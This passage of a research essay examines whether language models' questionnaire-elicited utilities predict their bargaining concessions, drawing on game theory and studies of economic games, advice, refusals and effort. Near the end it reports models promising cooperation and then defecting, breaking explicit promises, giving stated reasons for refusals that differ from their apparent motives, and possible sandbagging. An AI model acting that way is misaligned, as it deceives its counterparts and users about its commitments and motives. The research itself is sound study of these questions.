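
The last column depends on the substitute job as much as on A, B and C. The model could accept giving up A if the substitute were worth 0.6, and would have to refuse to give up B and C if the substitute were worth 1.3.

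An agent may have reason to refuse an acceptable offer, because a better one may follow. In the scheme of Faratin and colleagues, an agent accepts an offer only if it scores higher than the counter-offer the agent is about to make. The agent can refuse an offer in one round and accept the same offer in a later one merely because time has passed. So the utilities and the no-deal value identify offers that the model should always refuse, but only in the last round do they identify offers that it should accept.

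The no-deal value also affects what the model should propose. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, work out the best sequence of offers for an agent that has an estimate of how likely the other side is to accept each deal. Suppose the model has time for only one proposal. It thinks that the other agent would accept C alone with a probability of 50%, and B and C together with a probability of 90%. The expected utilities are

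C alone: 0.5 × 1.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.25

B and C: 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.16.

The model should offer C alone. With a no-deal value of 0, the same calculation would give 0.85 for offering C alone and 1.08 for offering both jobs, so it should offer both. Florijn and colleagues illustrate the general pattern that a good fallback makes it rational to try for a better deal at a higher risk of failure. The best offer also depends on the model's beliefs about the other agent. If the model put the chance of the other agent accepting C alone below 40%, it should offer both jobs even with its fallback of 0.8.

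When there is time for two proposals, offering C first and then both jobs has an expected utility of 1.43, while the reverse order has about 1.21. Florijn and colleagues show that the best sequence always runs from the deal with the highest utility for the agent to the one with the lowest, provided that the chances of acceptance don't change. A model that makes a small concession and then a larger one may therefore be following a plan rather than changing its mind or yielding to pressure.

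A negotiator's behaviour therefore depends on much more than its utilities. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each party by the worst price it would accept, the value of its outside option, its urgency, its strategic stance (for example, conciliatory or aggressive), and its beliefs about these features of the other party. The paper's price negotiations assign the tested model only a price limit and let the rest of its behaviour emerge, so its urgency and stance can come from its training even when the payoff does not.

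### Where the settlement falls

Several deals in the table would benefit both agents, and individual rationality isn't enough to select one. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed a rule for doing so. He assumed that both parties are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill and fully know each other's preferences. He set conditions on the outcome rather than modelling the offers. No other available deal may be better for both parties. Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen must not change the outcome. If the parties are in symmetrical positions, they must gain equally.

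Nash proved that the only settlement satisfying these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal. If the model gives up C, its gain is 1.7 − 0.8 = 0.9 and the other agent's is also 0.9, so the product is 0.81. Giving up B and C produces gains of 0.4 and 1.5, for a product of 0.60, and giving up B alone produces a product of 0.36. The Nash solution is thus for the model to give up C and keep the other two jobs. Adding B to the deal would multiply the other agent's gain by 1.67 but divide the model's by 2.25, so the product would fall.

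Nash also allowed deals that include a lottery. With lotteries, the product peaks at about 0.817, when the model concedes C and has a 15% chance of also conceding B. Two agents in a chat are unlikely to agree to that deal, and without lotteries the predicted concession is C alone.

The Nash solution depends on the exact distances between utilities. Suppose A were worth 1.35 and B 0.35, with C still at 0.2. The model would rank all eight packages and the no-deal outcome exactly as before, but giving up B and C would now leave a gain of 0.55. The product would be 0.825, and the Nash solution would be to give up both jobs. If the model answered every comparison in a questionnaire unanimously, its answers would be the same in both cases.

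The Nash solution does not require the two agents' utilities to share a unit. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects, and Bill gives away a ball that has a utility of 2 for him and 1 for Jack. The two numbers are on different scales, so this isn't a mistake. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would multiply every product by ten and would not change which deal is best. Adding utilities across parties does require a shared unit. Albayaydh and Zhao measure the efficiency of a deal by the sum of all the agents' valuations, which works when an experimenter assigns those valuations in dollars. In the three-job example, the sum is 2.6 if the model gives up C and 2.7 if it gives up B and C, so the second deal looks more efficient. Doubling the model's utilities changes none of its preferences, but the sums become 4.3 and 3.9, and the first deal then looks more efficient.

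Other conditions besides Nash's are also reasonable. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from a different set and derives a different unique settlement, in which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. In the example, the model would give up C and about a 31% chance of B. *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining* (Roth, 1978) shows that the Nash solution corresponds to a neutral attitude to strategic risk, which comes from the bargaining itself rather than from a lottery with known odds. A model could be neutral about coin tosses but averse to uncertainty about what the other agent will do. It might then settle for less than Nash's rule predicts, even with the same utilities.

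### How patience changes the terms

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the offers themselves. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and proposes another. Suppose the language model and the other agent have agreed on A and C and have only B left, which they can divide by the hour. Neither gets any of B until they agree, and the language model proposes first.

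Delay makes each player's share less valuable. If the model values a share one round later at a fraction d₁ of its present value, and the other agent at a fraction d₂, the model should offer just enough to make the other agent willing to accept. That is d₂ times what the other agent could get by rejecting and proposing next. The same reasoning applies when the other agent proposes. Solving the two conditions together gives the model a share of

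(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

When both fractions are 0.9, the model gets 53% of the hours. If the other agent is much less patient, with d₂ at 0.5, the model gets 91%. If the model is the less patient one instead, it gets 18%. The formula doesn't include the model's value for B (0.5) or the other agent's (0.6).

Rubinstein also considered a fixed cost for each round of bargaining, which gives even more extreme results. If each round costs the model less than it costs the other agent, the model gets all of B. So a questionnaire could measure the value of B perfectly and still not help predict how the agents divide it.

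Rational players in this game agree on the first offer because each can work out what would follow a rejection, so there are no visible concessions to explain. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows that if the game is changed slightly, so that the players' payoffs during each round of disagreement depend on a further game between them, bargaining can have several equilibria, some with delay. Another common reason for gradual concessions is uncertainty about the other side, which is normal when two language models meet for the first time.

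### How fast concessions come

Designers of negotiating software usually don't derive the pace of concessions from theory. They choose it. Faratin and colleagues reasoned that an agent which doesn't know the other side's utilities can't compute an optimal settlement, so they gave their agents simple rules for the next offer. The best known of these lower the agent's demands as a deadline approaches. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) gives the basic form as

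α(t) = t^(1/β),

where t is the fraction of the available time that has passed and α is the fraction of the way the agent has moved from its opening demand to its limit. When β is 1, the agent concedes at a steady rate. Below 1, it holds out and concedes near the end, which negotiation researchers call Boulware. Above 1, it concedes most of the way early on and counts as a Conceder.

In the example, the model's demand starts at 1.9, the value of keeping everything, and falls to 0.8, the value of no deal. Suppose there are 20 rounds, and in each one the model offers the deal that is best for the other agent among those that meet its current demand.

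| Type | β | Model first offers C | Model first offers B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 0.2 | Round 15 | Round 19 |
| Steady | 1 | Round 4 | Round 13 |
| Conceder | 5 | Round 1 | Round 3 |

All three paths follow from the same utilities and the same no-deal value. They contain the same deals in the same order, and none includes giving up A. The final deal may differ, since it depends on when the other agent accepts.

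Each path can be rational. If the model loses nothing by waiting and the other agent is in a hurry, holding out until round 15 is sensible. If the other agent may leave at any moment, the model should offer C at once, because waiting risks a gain of 0.9 for at most another 0.2. Faratin and colleagues also describe rules under which an agent disregards time and imitates the other side, for example by matching the percentage of its last concession. A model that follows such a rule will concede quickly to a generous partner and slowly to a stubborn one, even if it has the same amount at stake with both.

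### What a questionnaire leaves out

In the example, every job had a utility on a common scale, a package's utility was the sum of its jobs' utilities, and reaching no deal also had a value. The usual questionnaires don't provide any of these directly.

The 500 outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study are mostly single events, such as receiving a pet parrot, but a negotiator has to compare packages. Adding up fitted utilities is not a valid way to value a package without further work, because the scale has no natural zero. If jobs A, B and C have utilities of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.2, A is worth more than B and C together (1.2 against 0.7). Adding 1 to every utility changes no prediction about single jobs, but B and C together would then be worth more than A (2.7 against 2.2). Zhou and Ackerman shift their fitted utilities so that they average zero within each subject area. The same shift would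 give the three jobs utilities of 0.57, −0.13 and −0.43, which sum to zero before rounding. The model would then appear to prefer A alone to all three jobs, even though it would be glad to have each of them.

Researchers could avoid the problem by asking about packages directly, with options such as "you do A and C". This would also test whether the utilities are additive. The questionnaire would be short for three jobs, which form only eight packages, but ten jobs form 1,024, and researchers would have to choose a sample.

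The missing no-deal value is easier to fix in principle. A questionnaire can include an outcome in which the talks fail, as long as it specifies what happens next. Ford and colleagues include such a baseline in one of their questions by treating the most a user would pay for an item as its value relative to not buying it. These valuations often disagreed with the models' direct comparisons of two offers. This is a problem for bargaining because a negotiator has to use the same scale to judge whether a deal beats no deal and which deal is better.

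*AI Wellbeing* reports a zero point on the utility scale that separates good experiences from bad ones. Williams (2026) explains in *Do bots feel bad?* that these utilities come from showing a model two transcripts of conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asking which made it happier. Even if that zero is sound, a deal can be above it and still be worse than no deal. Keeping B and C is worth 0.7, which is good in this sense but worse than the substitute job.

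Utilities are also hard to compare between models, because the noise in each model's answers sets the unit of its scale. If one model's utilities for A and C differ by 1 and another's differ by 2, the second may have a stronger preference or may just answer more consistently. This doesn't affect the Nash product, or arguments that compare each agent's options only with one another. But two separate questionnaires can't show that the other agent "needed C more" than the model did, so they can't show that a fair-minded model should have given it up for that reason.

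Questionnaires are also of little use for measuring patience. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums between one month and five years later, and found that GPT-4o discounted the delayed money along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to do. But a dialogue between two models may be over in a minute, and the answers about money don't indicate whether another round of talking makes a deal worth less to a model, or by how much.

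### Which observations would count against the utilities

The model would most clearly contradict its elicited utility function by giving up A and keeping C. It would be left with 0.7 instead of 1.7, and the other agent would gain 0.3 instead of 0.9. Both would do better if the model gave up C, whatever units their utilities are in. Patience, stance and attitude to risk couldn't explain the choice, because the model could have offered C at the same moment with at least as good a chance of success. Generosity couldn't explain it either, because C was also the more generous offer. The only remaining explanation would be that the model didn't know what the other agent wanted, so the other agent must already have made it plain that it preferred C to A and would accept C.

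Accepting less than the no-deal value would also count against the utilities. The model would do this if it gave up A alone, or both A and C. This evidence is somewhat weaker because generosity could explain it. If the model counts half of the other agent's gain as its own, giving up A is worth 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, more than the no-deal value of 0.8. A questionnaire about only the model's own jobs would miss this, so a careful one would describe who does which job in every outcome. The evidence also depends on the model having understood that it would get the substitute job if the talks failed.

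In the final round, refusing to give up B and C would also be a contradiction, since the model would be choosing 0.8 over 1.2.

None of these should count if it happens only once, because the fitted utilities imply some inconsistency. If each outcome's utility has a variance of 0.5, a model choosing directly between deals worth 1.7 and 0.7 should pick the worse one about 16% of the time, and a model choosing between 0.8 and 0.7 should do so about 46% of the time. Accepting the loss of A in half of the negotiations would therefore be close to what the questionnaire predicts, but accepting it in 19 out of 20 would not.

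Many concessions that look like weakness are consistent with the elicited utilities. The model can give up both B and C, two of its three jobs, and still end up 0.4 above its no-deal value. It can concede them in round 3 or hold out until round 19, open by demanding everything, or reject an offer in round 5 that it accepts in round 15. If the no-deal outcome were bad enough, for instance a job that the model ranks below having none, it could even give up all three jobs without contradicting its questionnaire answers.

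## Whether elicited preferences carry over to games against another player

The published study closest to a direct test uses games instead of dialogue. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models a questionnaire about dividing tokens between themselves, another person and environmental causes. The same models then played games in which their moves affected their own earnings, a partner's earnings and the environment. In the most relevant condition, nobody told the models what to value. A model that gives up tokens for its partner's benefit in such a game makes a concession, but the two never talk. The study therefore tests whether elicited utilities predict moves, which is only part of predicting concessions in dialogue.

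### The questionnaire and the games

The questionnaire combined fifteen instruments, for a total of 220 questions. Ten are established in behavioural economics, and the researchers designed the other five. Many questions require the model to choose between two ways of dividing tokens between itself and a passive recipient. Others offer nine or more divisions. In a price list, each row offers a choice between some number of tokens for the model and ten tokens for an environmental cause. The row where the model switches shows roughly how many tokens it would forgo to give the cause ten. The outcomes are therefore quantities of a few goods, unlike the 500 assorted events that Mazeika and colleagues used.

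Economists trust such instruments because they predict what people do in other settings. One of the fifteen instruments measures social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's payoffs relative to their own. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that this measure correlated with cooperation in an earlier experiment where people played an alternating-move game. Nobody had established the same for language models.

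Each of the three games lasts one to five rounds. In every round, the model and its partner each receive ten tokens and simultaneously choose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays something to the other player, so that contributions normally raise joint earnings.
- In the collective-risk game, both players risk losing part of what they keep if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold.
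- In the common-pool game, the number is the effort a player spends on extracting from a shared stock, which can collapse.

The games also have an environmental outcome, which the prompt reports separately and never adds to anyone's earnings.

The partner follows a fixed script, which the prompt discloses to the model. Some partners always choose the same number, and some copy the model's previous move. Others punish a low contribution by contributing nothing for one round. Because the model knows the rule, a surprising move is unlikely to come from a wrong guess about the partner. Such guesses are a common difficulty in interpreting negotiations. Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, all mid-sized and open. Each played with 24 personas and in a control condition without a persona.

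### Separating preferences from mistakes

To compare answers with moves, the researchers fitted the same utility function to both. In slightly simplified notation, it is

U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − q|X − Y| + eE] / 10,

where X is the model's total tokens, Y the partner's and E the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and e measure how much the model cares about material payoffs, inequality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. A negative q would mean that the model likes inequality. The altruism parameter a divides the material weight between the two players. At 0 only the model's own tokens count, and at 0.5 a token for the partner counts as much as one for the model.

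Suppose that in a public goods game each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and pays 0.8 to the other player. The partner contributes five tokens, and contributions don't affect the environment. If the model contributes all ten of its tokens, it ends the round with 10 and the partner with 16. If it contributes nothing, it ends with 14 and the partner with 8. A model with no concern about inequality should contribute everything if a = 0.5, because that raises the combined payoff from 22 to 26, and nothing if a = 0. It should switch from contributing nothing to contributing everything when a rises above one third.

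This calculation is for a single round. With several rounds, the same move can have different causes. If the partner copies the model's last move, contributing a token lowers the model's payoff by 0.4 now and raises it by 0.8 in the next round. A selfish model that plans ahead will contribute in every round except the last, while one that considers only the current round will never contribute. Inferring preferences directly from the early rounds would therefore make the selfish model that plans ahead look generous.

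Abels and colleagues therefore estimate the weights together with several ways a model might fail to maximise its utility. The model may give less weight to later rounds, or ignore them altogether in some decisions. It may choose noisily, picking better actions more often but not always. It may also tend to repeat its previous move, or occasionally pick at random. The fitting procedure searches for combinations of weights and imperfections that make the observed moves likely. The questionnaire has no later rounds, so its fit includes only noise and random picks.

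*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) provides independent evidence that flaws in how models play affect their choices. It found that models often had accurate internal information about a game but only weakly converted it into good actions, and that they tended to favour particular action letters. Estimating such flaws jointly with preferences separates the two only imperfectly. A low contribution may fit either selfishness or short planning about equally well, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not guarantee a unique answer.

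### Generous answers, self-interested play

In the control condition, all three models' questionnaire answers put altruism at about 0.5, meaning a token for the recipient counted about as much as a token for the model. In every game, altruism fell close to zero. All three models put a high weight on the environment in the questionnaire but a substantially lower one in the games, and in the common-pool game it was close to zero. Inequality received almost no weight in either setting. The models therefore showed more concern for money in the games than in the questionnaire, and favored their own money over the other player's much more strongly.

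Different utility weights can produce the same behaviour. In the collective-risk game, suppose the partner contributes four tokens towards a threshold of ten. If the threshold isn't met, there is a 70% chance that both players lose everything they kept in that round. A model that contributes nothing therefore loses seven tokens on average, so even a selfish model should contribute the missing six, which also benefits the partner. This is why the partner often did well in the collective-risk and common-pool games even though the fitted altruism was near zero.

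The researchers therefore also used the questionnaire weights alone to predict the outcomes of each game's final round, and compared these predictions with what the models did. In the final round there is no future to plan for, so a short planning horizon can't explain a mismatch. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than its questionnaire answers predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of their tokens and left the partner with little. Gemma's difference in that game was smaller. Environmental outcomes were often worse than predicted, but this varied by model and game.

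This is the best evidence available that a utility function fitted to a model's answers can wrongly predict what the model gives up. Unlike most studies of negotiation, it examines preferences that nobody assigned to the model, and it uses the same goods to fit the function and to observe the model's concessions.

The reason for the gap is less clear, because the two settings differ in more than the presence of an active partner. In the questionnaire, the recipient gets only what the model allocates. In the games, the partner has ten tokens of its own each round and follows a script, which might lead a model to give less. The utility function also has no term for reciprocity, so if a model contributes nothing because the prompt says that the partner will contribute nothing, this can appear in the fit only as low altruism. The comparison is weaker still for the environment, because the questionnaire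 offers donations to stated causes and the retirement of EU emission permits, whereas the games use abstract "experimental units". A model's concern for the permits could reasonably not extend to these units.

Reasoning may contribute as well. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that groups containing more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less in repeated games. If a multi-round game prompts a model to calculate and a simple division of tokens does not, the model may be less generous in the game than when dividing tokens.

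### From one game to another

Abels and colleagues used all the parameters fitted to one game, both the weights and the imperfections, to predict moves in a different game without refitting. The fitted parameters would be useless for this if moves reflected only the details of each game. The researchers compared the results with a benchmark based on the priorities stated in the model's persona and on the assumption that the model pursued them perfectly.

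The transferred fits predicted the chosen number at least as accurately as the benchmark in most cases. The exceptions were predictions of Qwen's play in the common-pool game, and of Muse's play in the public goods game from its common-pool play. Fits from the collective-risk game best predicted play in both other games. Estimates of the environmental and material weights also agreed more closely between games than between the questionnaire and the games.

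These results are encouraging for predicting a model's behaviour in one game from its behaviour in another, but they are averages over models with personas. The prompt contained the same persona instructions in both games, so part of what transferred was how the model follows those instructions. The evidence about the models' own preferences comes from the control condition, where altruism was near zero in all three games but the environmental weight differed between games.

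Allocation tasks like those in the questionnaire and games against another player also appear to draw on some of the same internal mechanisms. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a network's activity to push its behaviour in some direction, from a task in which a model divides money with a passive recipient. In a separate trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money with another player. Adding the vector raised this to 43.2%, and adding its reverse lowered it to 2.8%. The experiment shows that an intervention carries over between the two settings, but the model's generosity without the intervention could still differ greatly between them.

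### What persona instructions change

The personas describe priorities in ordinary language, such as caring only about one's own material outcome, caring only about the environment, or pursuing a mix of goals. Each persona corresponds to a target set of weights, so Abels and colleagues could check how closely the models' answers and moves followed the instructions. Across models and weights, the correlation between estimated and target weights was 0.83 in the questionnaire, 0.87 in the common-pool game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.92 in the collective-risk game.

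With instructions this explicit, most of the gap in altruism closed at the extremes. Estimates for personas with an altruism target of 0 averaged 0.01 in the questionnaire and 0.05 in the games, and those for a target of 1 averaged 0.96 and 0.93. The models may have no firm default for how much the other player should count. Without instructions, they may answer a questionnaire as a considerate assistant would and play a game as a player would.

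However, weights can correlate highly and still differ greatly in level. The persona that cares only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1. Its estimated weight was 0.95 in the questionnaire and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. Personas with no environmental concern still had an average environmental weight of 0.21 in the questionnaire, compared with 0.03 in the games. The games also barely distinguished moderate priorities, since material weights with targets of 1/3 and 1/2 were estimated at 0.47 and 0.48. Instructions control how personas rank in their concern for a goal more reliably than they control how much of that goal each will give up.

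Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found a similar split between order and level after changing a model by training instead of instructions. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described chatbot users as either helpful to others or exploitative. In a trust game, each copy could send part of $10 to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. Compared with the copies trained on helpful users, those trained on exploitative users scored lower on a trust questionnaire and, as expected, sent less to strangers. But they sent more than the original model. This last result did not hold for a second model, OLMo 3.1, whose copies trained on exploitative users sent less than the original.

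### Dividing a fixed sum

How a choice is described can matter as much as its payoffs, even without an active partner. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on a dictator game in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. Player A offers player B a share of a pot, and if B refuses, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish A should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 always offered nothing or nearly nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick mostly made low offers.

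The researchers then masked the game by describing the same payoffs in other terms. In one version, a currency trader chooses what discount to offer an institutional buyer, and can sell at full price if the buyer declines. Offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models dropped to zero. OLMo 2's offer fell from about half of the pot to about 6% in one version about a landlord and a tenant. But Phi 4 still recommended a discount of about half when the story was about a traveller selling leftover yen to an acquaintance.

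Preferences may still be stable if a discount for an institutional buyer and a fair share for a fellow player are treated as different outcomes, as they reasonably can be even when the sums are the same. But a questionnaire then predicts less about a negotiation, which also involves a setting and a relationship. Some of the apparent fairness in the equal splits may also come from imperfect recall of experiments. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by citing evidence that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. That evidence comes from a different game, in which both players get nothing if the offer is refused, and has no bearing on a game in which player A keeps the pot.

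Offers also varied with the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended an offer of about 1% when it advised player A, but offered 44% when told to be player A and 16% when addressed directly as a participant. The adviser prompt also included a reminder that player A wanted as many points as possible, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role. Demographic personas, such as a 54-year-old secretary in Dallas, explained much of the variation only in Gemma 3. Personas had strong effects in the study by Abels and colleagues, but the difference is unsurprising because those personas stated outright what to value.

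The two papers also show how much an assumed utility function can shape the conclusion. Cook and colleagues fitted a function in which a player values its own share and dislikes inequality, and inferred that most models dislike inequality more strongly than people do. Abels and colleagues found almost no concern for inequality. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because when the pot is fixed, a model that values both players' money equally is indifferent between all splits, and even the slightest dislike of inequality will lead it to split the pot equally. Cook and colleagues' function has no term for the other player's money, so it can explain the same choice only by a strong dislike of inequality.

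### Offers that the other side can refuse

In the ultimatum game, the simplest form of bargaining, one player proposes a split, the other accepts or refuses it, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models make offers as proposers and, separately, name the lowest share they would accept as responders. The stakes ranged from $10 to $10,000. The models played for themselves or advised a person, and the other player was a person or another AI.

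| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

A player who cares only about its own money should accept any positive offer and, if it expects the other player to be equally selfish, offer almost nothing. GPT-5 mini came close to this. At the other extreme, Mistral 7B gave away 62% of the money as a proposer but rejected offers well below half as a responder. No single set of weights in Abels and colleagues' utility function can explain both behaviors as preferences, because a model generous enough to give away 62% for the other player's sake would also accept a small share and let the other player keep the rest.

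A model's offer can depend on its beliefs about refusal as well as its preferences. Many models explained their offers by describing refusal as the main danger and large offers as the safe way to avoid it. Mistral 7B once advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9 to another AI. Araujo and Uhlig rightly warn that such explanations don't show how a model arrived at its offer, but the pattern suggests that a model may concede far more in a negotiation than its preferences require because it overestimates what the other side will demand.

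A model may also underestimate what another player will demand. When the DeepSeek model advised a person on what to offer another AI, it suggested less than it would accept on average in the other AI's place. A copy of DeepSeek would have rejected all of these offers. So even a model's demands as a responder poorly predict its offers as a proposer.

Averages also hide large differences between situations. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 72 percentage points less when it advised a person than when it played for itself. Four of the six models became less generous as the stakes rose, while Gemma 3 offered more and GPT-5 mini hardly changed. Most of the models were quite consistent within a given situation, so their offers were predictable from the stakes and the players' identities. The models are old and several are small. None of them answered a preference questionnaire before playing, so the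 results show how offers vary with the situation but don't test elicited utilities.

### From moves to words

Abels and colleagues' result does not settle what a model will concede in conversation. Even within their games, it may not hold under other wordings, because they used one description per game and one wording per persona, and the masking experiments show how much a new description can change the results. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable check for simpler games, which is to keep the payoffs fixed, rewrite the scenario and test whether behaviour under one wording predicts behaviour under another. The three models are also much weaker than the strongest current ones, which might be more consistent between questionnaire and game, or might calculate more and share less.

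In the games, models gave up less than their answers predicted, but the direction of this mismatch is particularly unsafe to generalise to dialogue. A conversation adds direct requests, reasons and the chance of disappointing someone, and a model trained to be agreeable might respond by giving up more. The generous ultimatum offers suggest that this could happen even without pressure from the other side.

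The study also doesn't show which of several things a model gives up first. That order depends only on how the model ranks the outcomes, whereas the games tested how a model trades one good against another. A model could misstate how much it cares about a partner's earnings and still rank the novel above the infographic in every setting.

The games do show that considerate answers are not sufficient evidence that a model will give up something of value to another party. Considerate words in a dialogue are not sufficient either. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from repeated games in which agents can send messages. In one, Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. In others, agents did as they had said. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often agents break their word, and some failures may be confusion, since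 Claude once described mutual defection as cooperation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found that a Qwen model broke 13.3% of the 143 explicit promises it made in a contribution game, about ten times the rate of any other model.

A model can therefore concede in a transcript and still keep what it promised to give up. Its words may then match its generous questionnaire answers while its actions match the self-interested play that Abels and colleagues observed. An experiment on concessions in dialogue would need to enforce the agreed terms, or at least record whether the model carries them out.

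## Whether elicited preferences carry over to advice, refusals and effort

In a single turn of a negotiation, an agent may choose what to offer, recommend terms, refuse a request and work to get a better deal. An elicited utility function might predict some of these behaviours and not others. Researchers have tested several of them separately, usually by measuring a model's preferences in one set of conversations and its behaviour in another. None of these tests involve bargaining, so they show how far preferences carry over to other behaviour but don't directly show whether preferences predict concessions.

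### Advice and refusals

Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on 72 entities a person might donate to. They asked each model which entity in each of the 2,556 possible pairs has the more positive impact on the world, and turned the answers into chess-style ratings. In separate conversations, a user who had just won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. Ratings based on this advice correlated with the preference ratings at 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model.

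The correlations are so high partly because the two questions are nearly the same. Someone who wants to give money away presumably wants it to do good, so advising them requires the same judgement as the preference question. The models also ranked 36 of the entities in a single list, and these rankings correlated with the preference ratings at 0.91 to 0.92, so the advice matched the pairwise preferences at least as well as this second measure of preferences did. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91.

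These results are strong evidence that a model's ranking carries over to a new conversation in which somebody asks for advice. They are much weaker evidence that the model wants the highly ranked entities to get the money, because a model without that wish would give the same advice if it answered honestly.

The same experiment measured refusals. Models often declined to pick an entity, so the researchers repeated each question up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Questions with two low-ranked entities drew more refusals than the entities' separate effects would predict.

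The models' stated reasons for refusing revealed little about this pattern. One model cited its neutrality in about nine out of ten refusals, whether it ranked the entities high or low, yet it refused more often for the ones it ranked low. An agent in a negotiation might similarly cite principle when it declines to discuss certain terms, even if its ranking influences which terms it avoids. But rejecting an offer can mean losing a deal, whereas the model in this experiment gave up nothing by declining to give advice.

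### Working for a preferred cause

Slama and colleagues then tested whether models perform better when the work benefits entities they prefer. A user told the model that a correct answer to a reading-comprehension question would win a cash prize, which the user would donate to a named entity. Each model answered 9,427 yes-or-no questions for every entity. In two models, accuracy rose with the entity's rating, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third showed a weak negative correlation, and the other two showed no clear relationship.

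Even for the model with a correlation of 0.64, the effect is tiny. The model answered 88.9% of the questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred ones. The difference produces a high correlation because averaging over thousands of questions removes most of the noise. Nobody could detect a difference this small in a single conversation.

The researchers also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, including web research and cybersecurity puzzles, and again promised donations. They found no significant difference between each model's performance for its five favourite entities and for its five least favourite. However, the test could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in reading comprehension. Each model made 1,325 attempts at the research tasks for each group of entities. If it succeeded about half the time and the attempts were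 independent, chance would typically shift the difference between the groups by about two percentage points. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

One explanation they propose is that training models to be helpful suppresses the influence of preferences. In these tasks, working badly for a disliked cause would mean letting down the user. In a negotiation, such training might instead lead a model to concede more.

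### A prize that models do not work harder for

Zhou and Ackerman tested effort more directly, using utilities fitted by Mazeika and colleagues' method. Seven models made forced choices within four groups of outcomes. Three groups were about saving lives, with one varying religion, one nationality and one animal species. The fourth consisted of political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

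For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once when promised an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once when promised an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers ran further comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the judges could detect the difference.

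| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try harder | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |
| High-ranked outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% |

The result for high-ranked outcomes is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. High-ranked outcomes produced a reliable advantage in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas a few sentences telling the model to try harder did so in 25. The judges declared ties in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. If the preferences affected quality at all, the effect was far smaller than that of those few sentences.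 These figures are compatible with an effect as small as the one Slama and colleagues found in reading comprehension, so the two studies don't conflict.

Critics have suggested that the models may already have been writing as well as they could. This is ruled out because the models wrote better when told to try harder than when a prompt promised only to fund care at a children's hospital. High-ranked outcomes brought no improvement over that same prompt. Another possibility is that training models to write well whatever the stakes may have removed an earlier link between their preferences and writing quality. This is harder to rule out, because the study included no models from before that stage of training. Even if this explanation is right, the preferences still don't act as incentives in the models that people use.

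Another objection is that the models may have recognised the scenario as fake. A model that doesn't believe a sponsor will save 1,000 people has no reason to write a better essay for their sake. The researchers reply that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did lower the quality of the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed such suspicions. The lower quality shows that the models took the promised outcome into account, but a model could react to a mention of harm without believing it would happen, so the reply is only partly convincing.

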